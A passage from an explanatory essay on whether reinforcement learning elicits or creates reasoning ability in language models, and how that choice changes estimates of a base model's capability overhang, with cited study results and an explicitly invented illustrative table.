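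Longer training did more. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues consider a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They also took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model got right only after RL, and found that the model from before RL could solve all of them within 64 attempts. These problems were not especially hard for it, though, since it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts.

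On balance, short RL runs on familiar mathematics seem mostly to elicit ability the model already has. The case that RL creates new ability is strongest where pretraining covered the parts of a task but not the whole, and the training problems are hard but not impossible for the model. It is unclear how this applies to the leading models, because none of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and companies now run RL on long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might get past the limit they found.

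### How the answer changes a base model's overhang

The choice between these accounts can reverse the trend as well as change the size of the overhang. Suppose that researchers apply RL to an older and a newer base model, with these invented results on the same problems:

| Share of problems | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on one attempt before RL | 20% | 30% |
| Added by RL, but within the base model's reach in 256 attempts | 15% | 25% |
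| Added by RL, and never solved by the base model | 20% | 5% |
| Solved on one attempt after RL | 55% | 60% |

If we count all of RL's effect as elicitation, the overhang was at least 35 points for the older base model and 30 for the newer one, so this lower bound has fallen. If we count only solutions the base model could already produce, the lower bound has risen from 15 points to 25. If we treat RL as making a new model, these results don't measure the base model's overhang at all.

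The argument that RL has used up much of the overhang since GPT-4 also depends on whether RL is counted as eliciting existing ability or creating new ability. If RL mostly creates ability, GPT-4's overhang was smaller and has shrunk less since then. The distinction makes little practical difference, however, for a developer that publishes a base model's weights. Outsiders can run RL on those weights too, so a safety margin has to cover the resulting gains, whether RL elicits or creates them.

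RL may also hide abilities. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions and trained another with RL on the same problems. On Minerva, the RL version scored higher with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the fine-tuned version scored higher with 256 attempts (67% against 55%). If a little further training could restore the solutions that RL had made rare, a model released after RL would have an overhang that its base model did not, and a tester who saw only the higher single-attempt score would have no reason to look for it.
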